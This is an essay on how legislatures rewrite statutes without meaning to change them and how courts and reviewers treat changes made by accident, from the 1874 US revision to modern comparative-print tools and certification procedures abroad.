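Jaicomo and Nelson work at the Institute for Justice, where Jaicomo leads a project on official immunity, and they want the Court to abandon the doctrine. They first answered Baude in 2023, in *Jaicomo and Nelson Respond to Codifiers' Errors*. They argue that "and laws" added something to the statute, while the dropped clause only reinforced words that remain. In their view, if "every person" who violates the Constitution "shall be liable", the statute never allowed an unwritten defense.

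Their 2026 article supports this with a history of such clauses. Early American courts tried hard to reconcile new statutes with existing law, even when this strained the new text, so legislatures began adding that a statute applied despite any law to the contrary. By the 1870s courts were reading statutes more literally, and people compiling codes routinely cut the clauses to save space. New Hampshire provides a close parallel. An 1840 law made railroads liable for fires started by their engines, "any law, usage or custom to the contrary notwithstanding". A revision three years later dropped the clause, but for decades afterwards the state's courts still held railroads liable whether or not they had been careless.

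The article convincingly explains why the clause disappeared. The revisers probably cut it deliberately for brevity, rather than by oversight as Reinert and Baude suspected. They also removed nearly identical clauses from the civil rights acts of 1866 and 1870. In 1968 the Supreme Court called the loss of the 1866 clause "immaterial".

It is less convincing about the effect. In 1883 the Court had called the same 1866 clause "very important" and said it gave its section "point and effect", although it found that another part of the statute preserved the meaning. Congress also seems to have thought such clauses could matter, because it restored one that the revisers had cut from a bankruptcy provision. Jaicomo and Nelson infer that members must have considered the civil rights clause unnecessary, but they found no evidence that anyone in Congress examined that omission. They also rely on the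 House's silence after Lawrence's comparison, but the House was just as silent about "and laws", which they agree was a different kind of change.

*Pierson* is the best reason to count the deletion as substantive. The Court read an immunity into a text that seemed silent on immunity. If the clause had still been there, the officers' lawyers would have had to explain it away. They might have succeeded, since a court determined to find an immunity might have decided that "custom, or usage" meant something else. But under the equivalence test, an edit that removes one side's best answer changes the law, even if the editor believed the deleted words only repeated the rest of the sentence.

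Baude already found the case against immunity strong. He published the 2023 reply in full and left readers to judge how much the clause adds to that case. Justice Sotomayor mentioned the clause in a 2024 statement, but the Court has not reconsidered *Pierson*.

### The repairs

Complaints about other errors began almost at once. In February 1875, eight months after enacting the revision, Congress passed *An Act to Correct Errors and Supply Omissions in the Revised Statutes*, which amended or struck out 64 sections and added two. The printer bound the act into the back of the first edition.

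Many of the corrections were to misprints. "Crease" became "increase", "persecuting" became "prosecuting", and one section gained a comma. Others restored rules that had dropped out of the law:

- A ban on sentencing soldiers to be "branded, marked, or tattooed".
- A bar on suing the government over property that the Army or Navy took or destroyed while suppressing the rebellion.
- An exception that kept crimes by one Indian against another outside a federal criminal provision.
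- The words "free white persons" in the law on who could become a citizen.

The last of these shows that such a correction is meant to restore the law as it was. The revisers had accidentally dropped a racist restriction, and Congress put it back because it had been the law. Whether the law should have contained it was a separate question, which Congress could have debated openly.

In December 1875 the secretary of war sent Congress further corrections from the heads of his department's bureaus. Congress passed another correction act in 1876 and a much longer one in February 1877, with many pages on the Army. The 1877 act replaced "any criminal offence" with "a felony" in a rule about who could enlist, for example, because the revision had barred recruits with minor convictions whom the old law accepted. The 1877 act has its own mistakes. Its opening clause misspells "errors" as "errorors",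 and it deletes a word from the military code that the 1875 act had already deleted.

Neither the 1875 act nor the 1877 act changed section 1979. Comparing Durant's hundred-odd corrections with the later ones doesn't show how much he missed, because some of the later corrections fixed printing errors that may have arisen after he finished, and nobody knows how many changes remain undiscovered.

Congress also ordered a new edition. The 1877 law authorizing it said the printed volume would be "legal and conclusive evidence" of the law, but in March 1878, before the book came out, Congress struck the words "and conclusive". Tress explains that Congress also let readers consult the original text of any act passed since December 1, 1873, the revision's cutoff date, and made that text prevail if it differed from the new edition. This protected the newer statutes from the new edition's mistakes,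 but not older ones such as the 1871 act, for which the Revised Statutes remained the authoritative text.

At least one judge went further. In *United States v. Moore* (1878), a defendant in Alabama challenged his indictment because one of the grand jurors had voluntarily fought for the Confederacy. Section 820 of the Revised Statutes disqualified such jurors. But Congress had repealed that rule in 1871, in section 5 of the same act that created the right to sue state officials, and the revisers had included it anyway. The judge held that the revision only restated the law more conveniently as it stood in December 1873, so including a repealed rule by mistake did not revive it. He cited the removal of "and conclusive" as support. By that reasoning, the words "and laws" would also have had no effect, but a century later the Supreme Court held that they did.

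### What the episode suggests for checking a rewrite

The instruction to leave the law alone probably did some good, since it led Durant and the House to reverse a large number of changes. But it couldn't prevent changes that the people doing the work didn't recognize as changes. The duty to explain changes had the same weakness. The commissioners took that duty seriously and commented on edits to other civil rights provisions, including one phrase they considered "evidently useless". They didn't comment on the 1871 section, presumably because they thought they had changed nothing that mattered. A list of substantive changes compiled by the editor, whether a person or a model, will tend to omit the edits that the editor misjudged. A reviewer therefore needs to see every deletion, even when the deleted words look like padding.

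Durant's second reading helped, but he had far too much to check, because three commissioners had spent six years on the work. Some of the later corrections came from people who used particular sections in their jobs, such as the War Department's bureau heads, who were likely to notice when a familiar rule was missing. Consulting them before the vote would have been easier than passing three correction acts. San Francisco did something similar when it asked its departments which reports they still needed.

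The revisers also helped later readers by printing a reference to the original act in the margin beside each revised section, including section 1979. Anyone who doubted the new wording could look up the old wording, which made errors easier to find. But a court can follow the original wording only if that wording still has legal authority, as it did under the first US Code. Even then, somebody has to notice the error, and readers have to compare two texts.

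Congress became much more cautious after 1874. Between 1897 and 1906 another commission prepared a revision of the general statutes, and this time its members could make whatever changes they thought best if they explained them. The House Committee on Revision of the Laws recalled that everyone praised the result but that Congress refused to adopt it as a whole, because the changes were "too numerous and too risky". Congress later enacted separate codes, drawn from the commission's work, for criminal law and the courts. When the committee proposed another revision in 1919, Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge in New York, wrote that he would have liked the revisers to have more freedom to improve the law. He assumed Congress would never allow it, for fear that important changes "might escape scrutiny".

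## How courts read a rewrite that was meant to change nothing

An unannounced change that escapes scrutiny may stay in the statute book for years before the difference between the old and new texts matters in a dispute and a court has to choose between them. Lawyers normally assume that a legislature that changes a statute's words intends to change the law. But when Congress enacts a general revision, US federal courts presume that the law stays the same unless Congress clearly expressed an intention to change it. The Supreme Court traces this presumption to at least 1884.

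### Two phrases from the 1948 revision

In 1948 Congress rewrote the Judicial Code, the statutes that govern the federal courts. The old section on where a patent owner could sue allowed a suit in the district of which the defendant was "an inhabitant", and the new one said "where the defendant resides". This small change in wording could matter because another section of the new code treated a corporation as residing wherever it did business. If that definition applied to patent cases, patent owners could sue companies in many more places.

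In *Fourco Glass Co. v. Transmirra Products Corp.* (1957), a West Virginia company faced a patent suit in New York. It had a regular place of business there, but nobody had shown that it had infringed the patent there. An appeals court read the two sections together and let the suit go ahead. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Committees of both houses had said that the revisers' notes explained every change in detail, and the note on this section called "inhabitant" and "resident" synonyms. For a corporation, both words had meant its state of incorporation. The Court also quoted the chief reviser, William Barron, who wrote that mere changes of phrasing showed no intent to change the meaning. Barron published this in 1949, after Congress had voted, so it is weak evidence of what members intended. Justice Harlan dissented, partly because he thought the notes were unclear and the Court had given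 them too much weight.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Finley v. United States* (1989), Finley sued the federal government over the runway lights at a San Diego airfield after a plane crash there killed her husband and two of her children. She wanted to add the city and the electric company to the case. Before 1948, federal courts could decide "any claim against the United States" of this kind. The 1948 revision changed the wording to "civil actions on claims against the United States". Finley argued that a civil action can include other defendants as long as one of its claims is against the government.

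Finley lost by five votes to four. The majority explained that "civil action" had become the standard term under the new rules of civil procedure, so the revisers had inserted it throughout the code. It also noted that the revisers had used unmistakable wording to expand the courts' power over some unfair competition claims, a change Barron listed among a dozen "major changes of law". The majority found it hard to believe that they had made a more radical change by adding two words to another section. The result was harsh, because Finley could sue the government only in federal court and so needed a second lawsuit for the other defendants. Shapiro, a lawyer on the government's side, later recalled finding the case "singularly unappealing".

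In both cases the new words could easily be read to mean the same as the old ones, and the Court had other reasons for its decision. Neither case shows what a federal court would do if the new words plainly contradicted the old ones. The presumption doesn't always prevail. In *Thiboutot*, the Court enforced the words "and laws" that the 1874 revisers had added to the civil rights statute.

### Clear new words in Texas

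The Texas legislature expressly promised that its 1981 Tax Code would not change the law, but the code clearly contradicted the old statute on who could claim a refund. The old statute allowed claims only from a person who had paid tax "directly to the state", while the code allowed them from "the person who paid the tax". The Texas Supreme Court considered this difference in *Fleming Foods of Texas, Inc. v. Rylander* (1999). Fleming, a wholesale grocer, said it had mistakenly paid sales tax on exempt packing materials. It had paid the tax to its suppliers, who passed it on to the state, so the old statute would have barred its claim.

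The act that created the code declared that "no substantive change in the law is intended by this Act". The state comptroller, who collects taxes, relied on that clause and on a regulation that still stated the old rule. An appeals court agreed with the comptroller, although it thought the new wording clearly favored Fleming. The Texas Supreme Court reversed, holding that a general statement of intent could not revive a provision the legislature had repealed or override a clear and specific section of the new code.

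The court made exceptions for obvious slips, such as a typographical error that drops a word, and for literal readings that lead to absurd results. Judges may still use the old text to interpret unclear new text. A year earlier, the same court had held that shortening "six months immediately preceding" to "six months preceding" changed nothing.

The Texas House of Representatives' *Review of Identified Appellate Court Decisions* listed the decision among those "clearly failing to properly implement legislative purposes". In 2001 the legislature passed a bill directing courts to give a nonsubstantive code the same meaning as the statutes it replaced. A more explicit bill, which passed the Senate 30–0 in 2009, would have required courts to apply the old meaning even if they found the new text unambiguous and irreconcilable with it, according to the House Research Organization's *Interpretation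 and application of nonsubstantive recodification bills* (2009).

Governor Rick Perry vetoed both bills, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that supports the *Fleming Foods* decision. The Austin Chronicle's *Whatever Happened to SB 2038?* (2009) quotes his objection that people may debate how to interpret a law's words, but "may not debate what those words are". The legislature did repair the refund section itself. Under the current *Tex. Tax Code Section 111.104*, only the person who "directly paid the tax to this state", or someone acting in that person's place, can file a refund claim.

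In Texas, therefore, a clause stating only that no change was intended had little effect once the new wording was clear. To have more effect, the clause would have to specify whether the old or the new text controls when they conflict. The court observed that the legislature could have kept the old provision in force and directed that it prevail, but had repealed it instead.

### Consolidation acts in England

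English judges take a position close to the Texas court's. In *Maunsell v Olins* (1974), when the House of Lords was still the country's highest court, Lord Reid described a "very strong presumption" that the drafters of a consolidation act had not substantially altered the law. But he was interpreting a section that he considered ambiguous. Two years later, the Lords explained when judges should look at the earlier acts at all.

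Estates Gazette's *Farrell and another v Alexander* reports that Mrs Farrell and her daughter, to get the tenancy of a London flat, paid the outgoing tenant, Mrs Alexander, £4,000 for fixtures that were worth less. They sued to recover the excess. The Rent Act 1968, a consolidation act, penalized "any person" who required such a payment as a condition of granting a tenancy. A 1920 act had said "a person shall not", and the Court of Appeal had held in 1921 that this meant only landlords. If that meaning had carried over to the 1968 act, Mrs Alexander could have kept the excess.

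The Farrells won, four to one. Lord Wilberforce complained that tracing the wording from act to act had taken four days of argument. He said judges should read a consolidation act by itself if reasonably possible, and go back to its predecessors only for a "real and substantial difficulty or ambiguity" that ordinary interpretation can't resolve. He thought this especially important for the Rent Act, which local courts had to apply and many tenants had to understand. Lord Simon agreed that the presumption against change applies only when the primary methods of interpretation fail. But *Farrell* isn't an example of a consolidation that lost something by accident, because Parliament had amended the rent acts between 1920 and 1968, and two of the judges thought the 1921 decision had been wrong from the start.

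The UK Supreme Court followed this approach in *R (on the application of Derry) v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue* (2019). The case concerned an act from a project to rewrite tax law in clearer language. Derry had lost £414,500 on shares and claimed the loss against the previous year's income, as the new act allowed. The tax authority relied on a schedule to a different act. The court sided with Derry. According to its press summary, settling tax bills by "legal archaeology" would defeat the purpose of the rewrite.

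That approach can give an old provision and its rewrite different effects. In the Upper Tribunal case *Roger Murphy v HMRC*, a taxpayer had made a similar claim under the act that applied before the rewrite. A lower tribunal rejected it, and he appealed, arguing that *Derry* should govern his case too. If the lower tribunal was right, the rewrite changed which year's income a taxpayer could set a loss against.

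### Which text did the legislature choose?

Supporters of the new text argue that it is the law because the legislature enacted it and repealed the old text. The best reply is that the Texas legislature also enacted the clause promising no change. The court answered that a specific section outweighs a general statement. That is a sensible way to settle a conflict between two ordinary rules, but if the clause matters only when a section is ambiguous, it adds almost nothing to the presumption that courts would have applied anyway.

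Their second premise is that people must be able to rely on the law in force. The Texas court quoted a 1922 opinion that called old session laws "for all practical purposes inaccessible to the average citizen". The premise holds even though old statutes are much easier to find now and many people learn the law from an agency or a lawyer instead. If the old wording could override the new, nobody could safely follow a section of the current code until someone had compared it with the old version. The premise also holds even though it isn't obvious that anyone in the Texas case had relied on the new text from the beginning. The comptroller's published regulation still stated the old rule, and Fleming had asked its suppliers to transfer their refund rights to it, a step that the new wording made unnecessary.

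The main argument against enforcing accidental changes is that members voted for the revision because they were promised it changed nothing. Ten Texas legislators told the court that enforcing such changes would damage the whole revision program. They had a point, because a legislature can pass a very long code only if its members trust the people who drafted it. The court replied that the legislature, not the drafting office, adopts a code, so the office's duty to leave the law alone doesn't limit what the legislature enacts. Members can also restore a lost provision by amendment, as Texas did, although that may come too late for people already in court.

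The presumption also rests on the premise that nobody should profit from an unannounced change. If courts enforce the new words, a lobbyist who gets an exception deleted keeps the benefit until somebody notices and persuades the legislature to act. The presumption takes that benefit away. But a rule strong enough to defeat the lobbyist also defeats an innocent person who read the published law and obeyed it.

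### A licensing act loses an exception

Suppose an old act requires a license for anyone who sells food to the public, "except at a charity event". A new act consolidates five licensing statutes and declares that it makes no substantive change. Its food section keeps the license requirement but omits the exception, and the drafters' notes don't mention the omission. An inspector then fines a volunteer $200 for selling cakes at a school fair.

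Under the presumption against change, the volunteer wins, because nobody clearly expressed an intention to end the exception. A federal court might still hesitate, because it would have to add an exception that the new text doesn't contain, and the Supreme Court didn't go that far in *Fourco* or *Finley*. The vetoed Texas bill would have required a court to add the exception.

Under *Fleming Foods*, the licensing agency wins because the new section is clear, and requiring a license for a cake stall is strict but not absurd. The volunteer's best hope is to show that the omission was an obvious clerical slip. An English court following *Farrell* would probably uphold the fine too, unless the volunteer found a real ambiguity, for instance in what counts as selling "to the public".

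Suppose instead that the old exception covered only charity events that sold no meat, and the new act keeps the exception but omits that limit. A volunteer reads the new act, sells hot dogs without a license and is fined. A court that presumes the rewrite changed nothing would rule against the volunteer for following the published law, while *Fleming Foods* would protect them.

Fairness to the person facing the fine is therefore a reason to apply the old text in one version and the new text in the other. A court could hold the government to whichever text is more favorable to the person the government wants to punish. Lord Russell came closest to this in his *Farrell* dissent, when he objected to reading a penal provision more widely than its language fairly required. But such a rule would not have settled the private dispute in that case, because any reading that helped Mrs Alexander would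 have hurt the Farrells.

### Why lawsuits catch so few changes

Courts act only when someone sues, and that can take a long time. The Supreme Court decided *Fourco* nine years after the revision and *Finley* 41 years after it, and *Fleming Foods* came 18 years after the Texas code. Even a decision may not end the argument. After *Fourco*, Congress amended the general section on where corporations reside, and the specialist patent appeals court concluded that the new definition applied to patent cases. In *TC Heartland LLC v. Kraft Foods Group Brands LLC* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court returned to the *Fourco* reading, overturning a quarter century of the appeals court's practice, according to PLI's *Supreme Court reverses 25 years of Federal Circuit patent venue law*.

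The people who sue are also unusual. Fleming was disputing a tax bill of about $354,000, which was enough to justify years of litigation. The volunteer with a $200 fine would probably pay it, and another who read the new act and bought a license would never know there was anything to dispute. Each lawsuit tests only the provision at issue, so a code with fifty accidental changes might need fifty such plaintiffs.

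Somebody also has to find the old text and show what it meant. In *Fourco*, the revisers' notes provided much of this information. Without such notes, a lawyer may have to reconstruct the history from several acts, as the lawyers in *Farrell* did.

The Texas regulation still contained the limit that the statute had lost, so a tool that checks regulations against statutes, like the one Virginia used, could have found the mismatch in 1982. But it would probably have marked the regulation as unauthorized and suggested deleting it. Under *Fleming Foods* that advice would have been legally correct, even though only the regulation still stated the original policy.

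### A regulation edited by a machine

These decisions all concern statutes that people rewrote. They don't settle how a court should read a regulation edited by a language model, and can be applied only by analogy. The presumption would fit in one respect, because it depends on the intention of the body that adopts the text, and an agency can intend a cleanup to change nothing whether a person or a model chose the words. The Texas court's distinction between the legislature and its drafting office leads to the same conclusion. The agency issues the rule and is responsible for it even if software produced the wording.

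The health department's edit to the ombudsman rule widened a cross-reference. A judge who applied the presumption would have a reason to keep the narrower reference if the wider one changed anyone's duties, while a judge who followed *Fleming Foods* would apply the wider one. The department's assurance of "no substantive impact" is weaker than the Texas clause because it appears in the explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself. But the department also used that assurance to skip public comment, so a court might set the edit aside for defective procedure without deciding which reading is better.

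The presumption that a rewrite changed nothing is less suitable when there is little evidence of what the drafters meant to change. In *Fourco* the Court could infer from the lack of a note that no substantive change was intended, because Congress had been told that the notes explained every change. A model's notes on its own edits may have the same gaps as the 1874 commissioners' comments, so a judge could infer very little from a missing note.

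An agency could avoid some of this uncertainty by identifying the earlier version in the rule itself and stating that the earlier version controls wherever the two conflict, perhaps for the first few years. The Texas legislature didn't do this. Such a clause would remove most of the benefit of a hidden change, but careful readers would have to check both versions until the period ended.

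## How legislatures check rewrites of existing law

Many disputes over rewritten statutes reach court because nobody noticed the change before the vote. Legislatures can guard against such changes by making drafters record what they did, bringing in outside reviewers, limiting what a cleanup may contain, or showing members the old and new words together, though each of these checks catches only some mistakes.

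### Tables that trace each provision

A derivation table lists every new provision beside the old one it came from. A disposition table lists every old provision and shows where it went in the new law. If an old section has no entry in the disposition table, somebody may have left it out by accident.

The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which prepares titles of the US Code for enactment, produces both disposition tables and derivation tables. Its disposition table marks each old section as, for example, restated, "repealed as obsolete", "repealed as unnecessary" or omitted but not repealed. Its derivation tables, which it calls source credit tables, list the old section, the original statute and every later amendment.

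These tables are good at catching lost sections. They also show outsiders judgments they can dispute, such as "repealed as unnecessary" beside a provision an expert knows well. They are much worse at revealing changes within a section. In the case of the invented licensing act that dropped an exception for charity events, a table would correctly show that the food section had moved from one act to another, but it would reveal the missing exception only if it broke the old section into smaller parts.

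An accurate table can also explain very little. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Table II—Revised Statutes 1878* marks sections 800 to 822 "Rep.", for repealed. That range includes section 820, the rule on Confederate jurors that the 1874 revisers had included by mistake. According to the table's key, "Rep." can mean either that Congress repealed a section before 1926, or that the editors left it out of the Code for another reason and Congress repealed it later.

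### The Law Revision Counsel's notes

Notes can explain wording changes that a table can't show. The Law Revision Counsel's mandate to remove imperfections from the law requires this in principle, because the office's amendments and corrections must be "separately stated".

The office starts with areas of law that it considers relatively uncontroversial, or "quiet", and prefers projects that an agency or a committee supports. One of its lawyers restates the law as a draft title and collects informal comments on it. One section of the finished bill contains the entire new title, and another repeals the old provisions. After the House Judiciary Committee introduces the bill, a formal comment period begins, and the office prepares an amendment with the corrections. The House typically passes the bill under an expedited procedure that limits debate, and the Senate passes it by unanimous consent.

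Few members will have read the bill by then, so checking depends mostly on the earlier comments and the revision notes. A revision note appears below the source table for its section and explains the new wording. The office later publishes the notes and tables in the Code, where lawyers can find them even decades afterward. The court in the *Fourco* patent case relied partly on such notes.

The weak point is that the drafter decides which revisions "require explanation", and the office writes notes only for those. The commissioners of the 1870s likewise decided which of their edits deserved a comment. Outside commenters may catch a change the drafter misjudged, and if they don't, the office can correct it in a follow-up bill.

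### The Tax Law Rewrite

Britain's Tax Law Rewrite produced unusually candid notes. In 1995 the tax authority recommended rewriting the law on direct taxes in simpler language, and the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, announced the project in 1996. He compared it to translating *War and Peace* "into lucid Swahili", according to the trade magazine Taxation (2009). When the government announced in 2009 that the project would close the following year, it had produced five acts and a set of regulations, with two more bills to come.

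The project could make only minor changes to the law, and it listed them in an annex to each act's official notes. Change 8 in the *Income Tax Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007), for example, concerns an allowance for married couples in which at least one partner was born before April 6, 1935. The allowance shrinks when the claimant's income passes a threshold.

1. **The old law.** For couples who married before December 5, 2005, the law measured income before subtracting the claimant's personal allowance. New rules covered later marriages and civil partnerships, but their drafters forgot to extend a cross-reference. For these couples, the law measured income after the subtraction.
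2. **The new law.** The act measures income before the subtraction for everyone.
3. **The reason.** The two sets of rules were supposed to match. As evidence, the note points out that the drafters had extended the same cross-reference in two other statutes.
4. **Who gains or loses.** The change is "adverse to some taxpayers in principle and in practice", but probably affects few people and small amounts.

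Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is £20,000 and a claimant has an income of £24,000 and a personal allowance of £7,000. Under the old wording, a claimant who married in 2006 had a countable income of £17,000 and kept the full allowance. Under the new wording, the countable income is £24,000, so the allowance shrinks. The edit corrects an obvious slip, but it is still a substantive change. A less careful drafter would have called it a technical correction. From this note, members of Parliament could learn that some people would pay more tax, and could object if they thought that unfair.

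Other entries in the same annex cover very different kinds of change:

| Change | Old law | New law | Effect according to the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Many provisions named the tax authority's commissioners | They name "an officer of Revenue and Customs" | Administrative only |
| 6 | Some newly registered blind people got an allowance for the previous year, but only by official concession | The statute grants it | Favorable in principle, with no practical effect |
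| 7 | Some couples with a nonresident partner could transfer allowances to each other | They can't if the partners qualify under different rules | Adverse to a few people |
| 9 | A trade had to be commercial throughout the tax year to avoid certain limits on loss relief | It has to be commercial throughout the period used to calculate its profits | Some gain and some lose |

Change 5 affected which tribunal heard some appeals, although it looks like just an updated job title. Appeals over claims made to the commissioners had gone to one specialist tribunal, while for most other claims a taxpayer could choose between two. The drafters recorded this consequence in a note and marked every affected provision in the act's table of origins, so that a reader starting from the table would find the note.

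The notes distinguish between effects "in principle" and "in practice", which is useful when officials already ignore the letter of the law. Change 6, for example, brought the statute into line with what the tax authority was already doing. But the distinction can also hide a change in taxpayers' rights, because a taxpayer can enforce a statute but may have trouble enforcing a concession.

### Changes that nobody listed

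A list of changes can include only those the drafters know about. New Zealand shows this better than Britain because it set up a body to look for unintended changes. It rewrote its income tax law in four stages between 1994 and 2007, and the last act listed its intended changes in a schedule, according to Inland Revenue's *Introduction and summary of the act*. Inland Revenue's *Rewrite remedial items* explains that a parliamentary committee had worried about unintended changes since an earlier stage, and recommended that a panel of tax specialists review any submission reporting one.

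The panel found unintended changes in the rewritten law. The 2004 act had let trustees pay the tax on a trust's income with imputation credits, which reflect tax that a company has already paid on its profits, but the 2007 act barred them from using tax credits for this purpose. The panel agreed that this change was unintended, according to Inland Revenue's *Rewrite Advisory Panel amendments*, and an amendment restored the credits. Another error wrongly applied a limit on interest deductions to certain companies. Some of the corrections were backdated to the 2005–06 tax year, so the people affected did not have to bear the loss.

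A panel like this is cheaper for a taxpayer than a lawsuit, and it can recommend a repair without deciding which text a court would prefer. But it depends on somebody noticing the mistake and reporting it. The method suits tax law because large companies and their accountants read it closely. A panel on the rewritten rules for a small welfare benefit might receive no submissions, even if the rewrite contained just as many errors.

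### Britain's joint committee

Another approach is to have people outside the drafting office confirm that a bill changes nothing important. In Britain, consolidation bills go to a joint committee of twelve members from each house. They have traditionally then passed with almost no floor debate.

This arrangement is hard to use when the old law needs small repairs before anyone can consolidate it. The UK's *Consolidation of Enactments (Procedure) Act 1949* therefore created a procedure for "corrections and minor improvements". These include resolving ambiguities, updating obsolete provisions and removing anomalies that are "not of substantial importance".

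The government lists the proposed corrections in a memorandum and publishes a notice in the official gazette explaining how the public can get a copy and respond. The joint committee must wait at least a month before considering the memorandum. The committee and the presiding officers of both houses must then each be satisfied that no correction is important enough to need its own act. If they are, Parliament treats the corrections as already law while it considers the bill. The bill then counts as pure consolidation, and members can't propose amendments to it.

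The House of Commons debated this trade-off in May 1949. According to Hansard (1949), the record of debates, Attorney General Hartley Shawcross listed five safeguards: advance publication, the right to comment, the committee's discussions, the presiding officers' certificate, and the House's power to reject the whole bill. Leslie Hale, a member of Shawcross's party, had already objected that nobody would want to reject a consolidation bill over one small matter, even if it was important to a large class of people. After hearing the list, Hale doubted that members would see the published notices, since even a hardworking member could not read every official paper each week. He proposed a second committee to watch for the notices, but Shawcross rejected the idea as duplication.

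Hale's argument about rejecting the whole bill was stronger. Members of the US Congress faced the same problem in 1999, when the four words on sound recordings were part of a spending bill that had to pass. But Shawcross's procedure would have helped earlier by giving musicians a month's notice and a place to send their objections. Its main limit is that committee members have to judge whether a change is important, and they can do this only for changes in the memorandum or ones they find themselves.

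The Marriage Act 1949 was the first to use the procedure. By 1995, a leading legal encyclopedia described the procedure as "no longer used in practice", according to WordDisk's *Consolidation of Enactments (Procedure) Act 1949*, although the standing orders of both houses still provide for it.

### New Zealand's four certifiers

New Zealand has a more formal process. Under its *Legislation Act 2019*, the attorney general publishes a draft program of revisions for each new Parliament and invites comments. The Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts most of the country's legislation, then prepares revision bills. Each bill goes to four certifiers: the president of the Law Commission, the solicitor-general, a retired High Court judge, and the chief parliamentary counsel.

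The certifiers may certify a bill if they are satisfied that the drafters used their revision powers appropriately and that the bill does not change the effect of the law except where the act allows it. They can demand changes before certifying it. The bill's explanatory note must also describe, in general terms, the inconsistencies and omissions that the drafters found and how they dealt with them.

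The exceptions are wider than the word "revision" suggests. A bill may make minor amendments to clarify Parliament's intent, resolve ambiguity or reconcile inconsistent provisions. It may also raise sums of money, other than penalties, in line with inflation, and move details from an act into regulations. Moving details into regulations can leave every current duty unchanged while letting ministers change the details later without a new act.

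A certificate is stronger evidence than a drafter's assurance because three of the four people who sign it don't run the office that wrote the bill, and they stake their own reputations on it. The fourth heads that office, so the process isn't fully independent, but that person also knows best where the difficult choices were. The certifiers probably can't compare every sentence of a long bill with the old law themselves, and the certificate doesn't show which ones they checked. Unlike Britain's 1949 procedure, New Zealand's lets the House amend the bill, so a member who spots a problem can fix it without defeating the rest.

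### Canada's single-member veto

Canada restricts what a cleanup bill may contain. Its program for minor amendments, which began in 1975, collects small corrections to many statutes and puts them in one bill. The Department of Justice Canada's *The Miscellaneous Statute Law Amendment Program* sets four conditions. A proposed amendment must not:

- be controversial
- involve spending public money
- prejudicially affect anyone's rights
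- create an offense or subject a new class of people to an existing one.

These criteria are more useful than the word "technical" because each one prompts a concrete question. The sound recording amendment would have failed the third criterion because it took away musicians' claim to recover their copyrights. Dropping the charity exception from the licensing act would have failed the fourth because it would have made volunteers at school fairs a new class of people who could break the law.

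The procedure reinforces the criteria. Before there is a bill, the government gives a list of proposals to a committee of each house, and any member of either committee can keep a proposal out by objecting to it. The objector doesn't have to win a vote or endanger the other corrections, which addresses Hale's complaint. The bill then usually passes without debate.

A veto works only if somebody recognizes the problem. Representative Howard Berman knew about the sound recording amendment and considered it a clarification, so he would not have vetoed it before he heard from the musicians. The veto also lets one mistaken or stubborn member block a harmless repair, although the government can still put it in an ordinary bill.

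The program is supposed to speed up minor amendments, but Parliament passed only 12 of these acts between 1977 and 2017, and none between 2001 and 2015. A thirteenth bill, covering 58 acts, passed the Senate in June 2024. The department's list of enacted bills still ends with 2017.

### Edits without a vote

New Zealand doesn't require a vote for the smallest corrections. The Legislation Act lets the Parliamentary Counsel Office make listed kinds of editorial change when it publishes a new version of a law. The office can fix misprints, modernize punctuation, replace "chairman" with "chairperson" and correct obvious errors in cross-references. The act gives the example of a statute that repeals section 85(3) of another act that has no section 85, where the context makes clear that Parliament meant section 75(3).

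More surprisingly, the list also allows the office to insert, omit or change "conjunctives and disjunctives", meaning words such as "and" and "or". In *Pulsifer*, the length of a prison sentence depended on how judges read one "and". As a general safeguard, the office may not make any change that "would change the effect of the provision" if Parliament enacted it.

That limit has more force than the one in the Texas Tax Code, a promise the legislature enacted alongside the new wording. New Zealand's editors have no power to alter the effect of a law, so a person harmed by an edit could argue that it was invalid from the start, but only if they knew about it. The office has to publish only a general outline of its changes, and it makes most of them without advance approval from a legislator or outside certifier. That process is reasonable for correcting a doubled "on", but it is much riskier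 for changing an "or" unless the office publishes the exact words it replaced.

### Showing members the changes

All these checks depend partly on what the drafters choose to point out, but a comparative print, the legislative term for a redline, shows every change whether or not the drafters think it matters.

When a US House or Senate committee reports a bill that would amend or repeal a statute, its report has to show the changes to existing law. The House has long required this under the Ramseyer rule, and the Senate's equivalent is the Cordon rule. According to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020), the House Rules Committee acknowledged that the House requirement no longer met the needs of members and the public. A bill can change after the committee reports it. The sound recording amendment, for example, came out of the final negotiations on the satellite bill,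 too late to appear in a committee's comparison.

In 2017 the House adopted a broader rule. Before members consider a bill that amends a statute, a searchable print on a public website must show how the bill would change current law. If the bill's text differs from the version the committee reported, a second print must show those differences.

Producing such prints is harder than comparing two documents, because most bills that amend US statutes contain only editing instructions, such as "strike 'may' and insert 'shall'". The House's software, now called the Comparative Print Suite, identifies the law a bill would amend, interprets the instructions, retrieves the current text, makes the edits and displays the result. The developers analyzed 28,014 bills and resolutions and sorted more than 284,000 phrases to build it. The House had spent about $1.4 million on the main contract by June 2020.

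The software also warns users when it can't carry out an instruction, which may mean the bill has a drafting error. It gives another warning when current law already includes the amendment. That warning might have caught the mistake in 1877, when Congress deleted a word it had already deleted two years earlier.

The Comparative Print Suite became available across the House in October 2022. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026) reports that in July 2026 all House staff could compare versions of a bill, and more than 400 who had taken an online course could also use the tools that show changes to current law. A Senate pilot had more than 70 users from members', committee and leadership offices, and surveys found strong demand for wider access.

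A comparative print would have shown the words "as a sound recording" being added to the definition of works made for hire, but not how the addition affected musicians. Comparative prints also don't show how an edit affects other provisions, or show non-textual amendments, which change how a law must be read without changing its words. In 1874, the House had a side-by-side comparison of the civil rights provisions and still missed two substantive changes.

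Comparative prints are least helpful for a complete restatement. A codification bill repeals hundreds of old sections and enacts a new title in their place, so a simple redline would show all the old text struck out and all the new text inserted. To find the real differences, a reviewer first has to match each new section to its source using a derivation table. Reviewing a large rewrite therefore requires a comparative print, a derivation table, and notes that explain the differences.

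### Why checking takes so long

Much of the delay comes from people rather than from writing the text. The Law Revision Counsel has to build a consensus on doubtful provisions, and it lists "few advocates, many stakeholders" among its obstacles. Congressional staff leave, their replacements have to learn the project, and policy bills take priority. Congress also keeps amending the old law, so the office has to keep updating every bill that hasn't passed.

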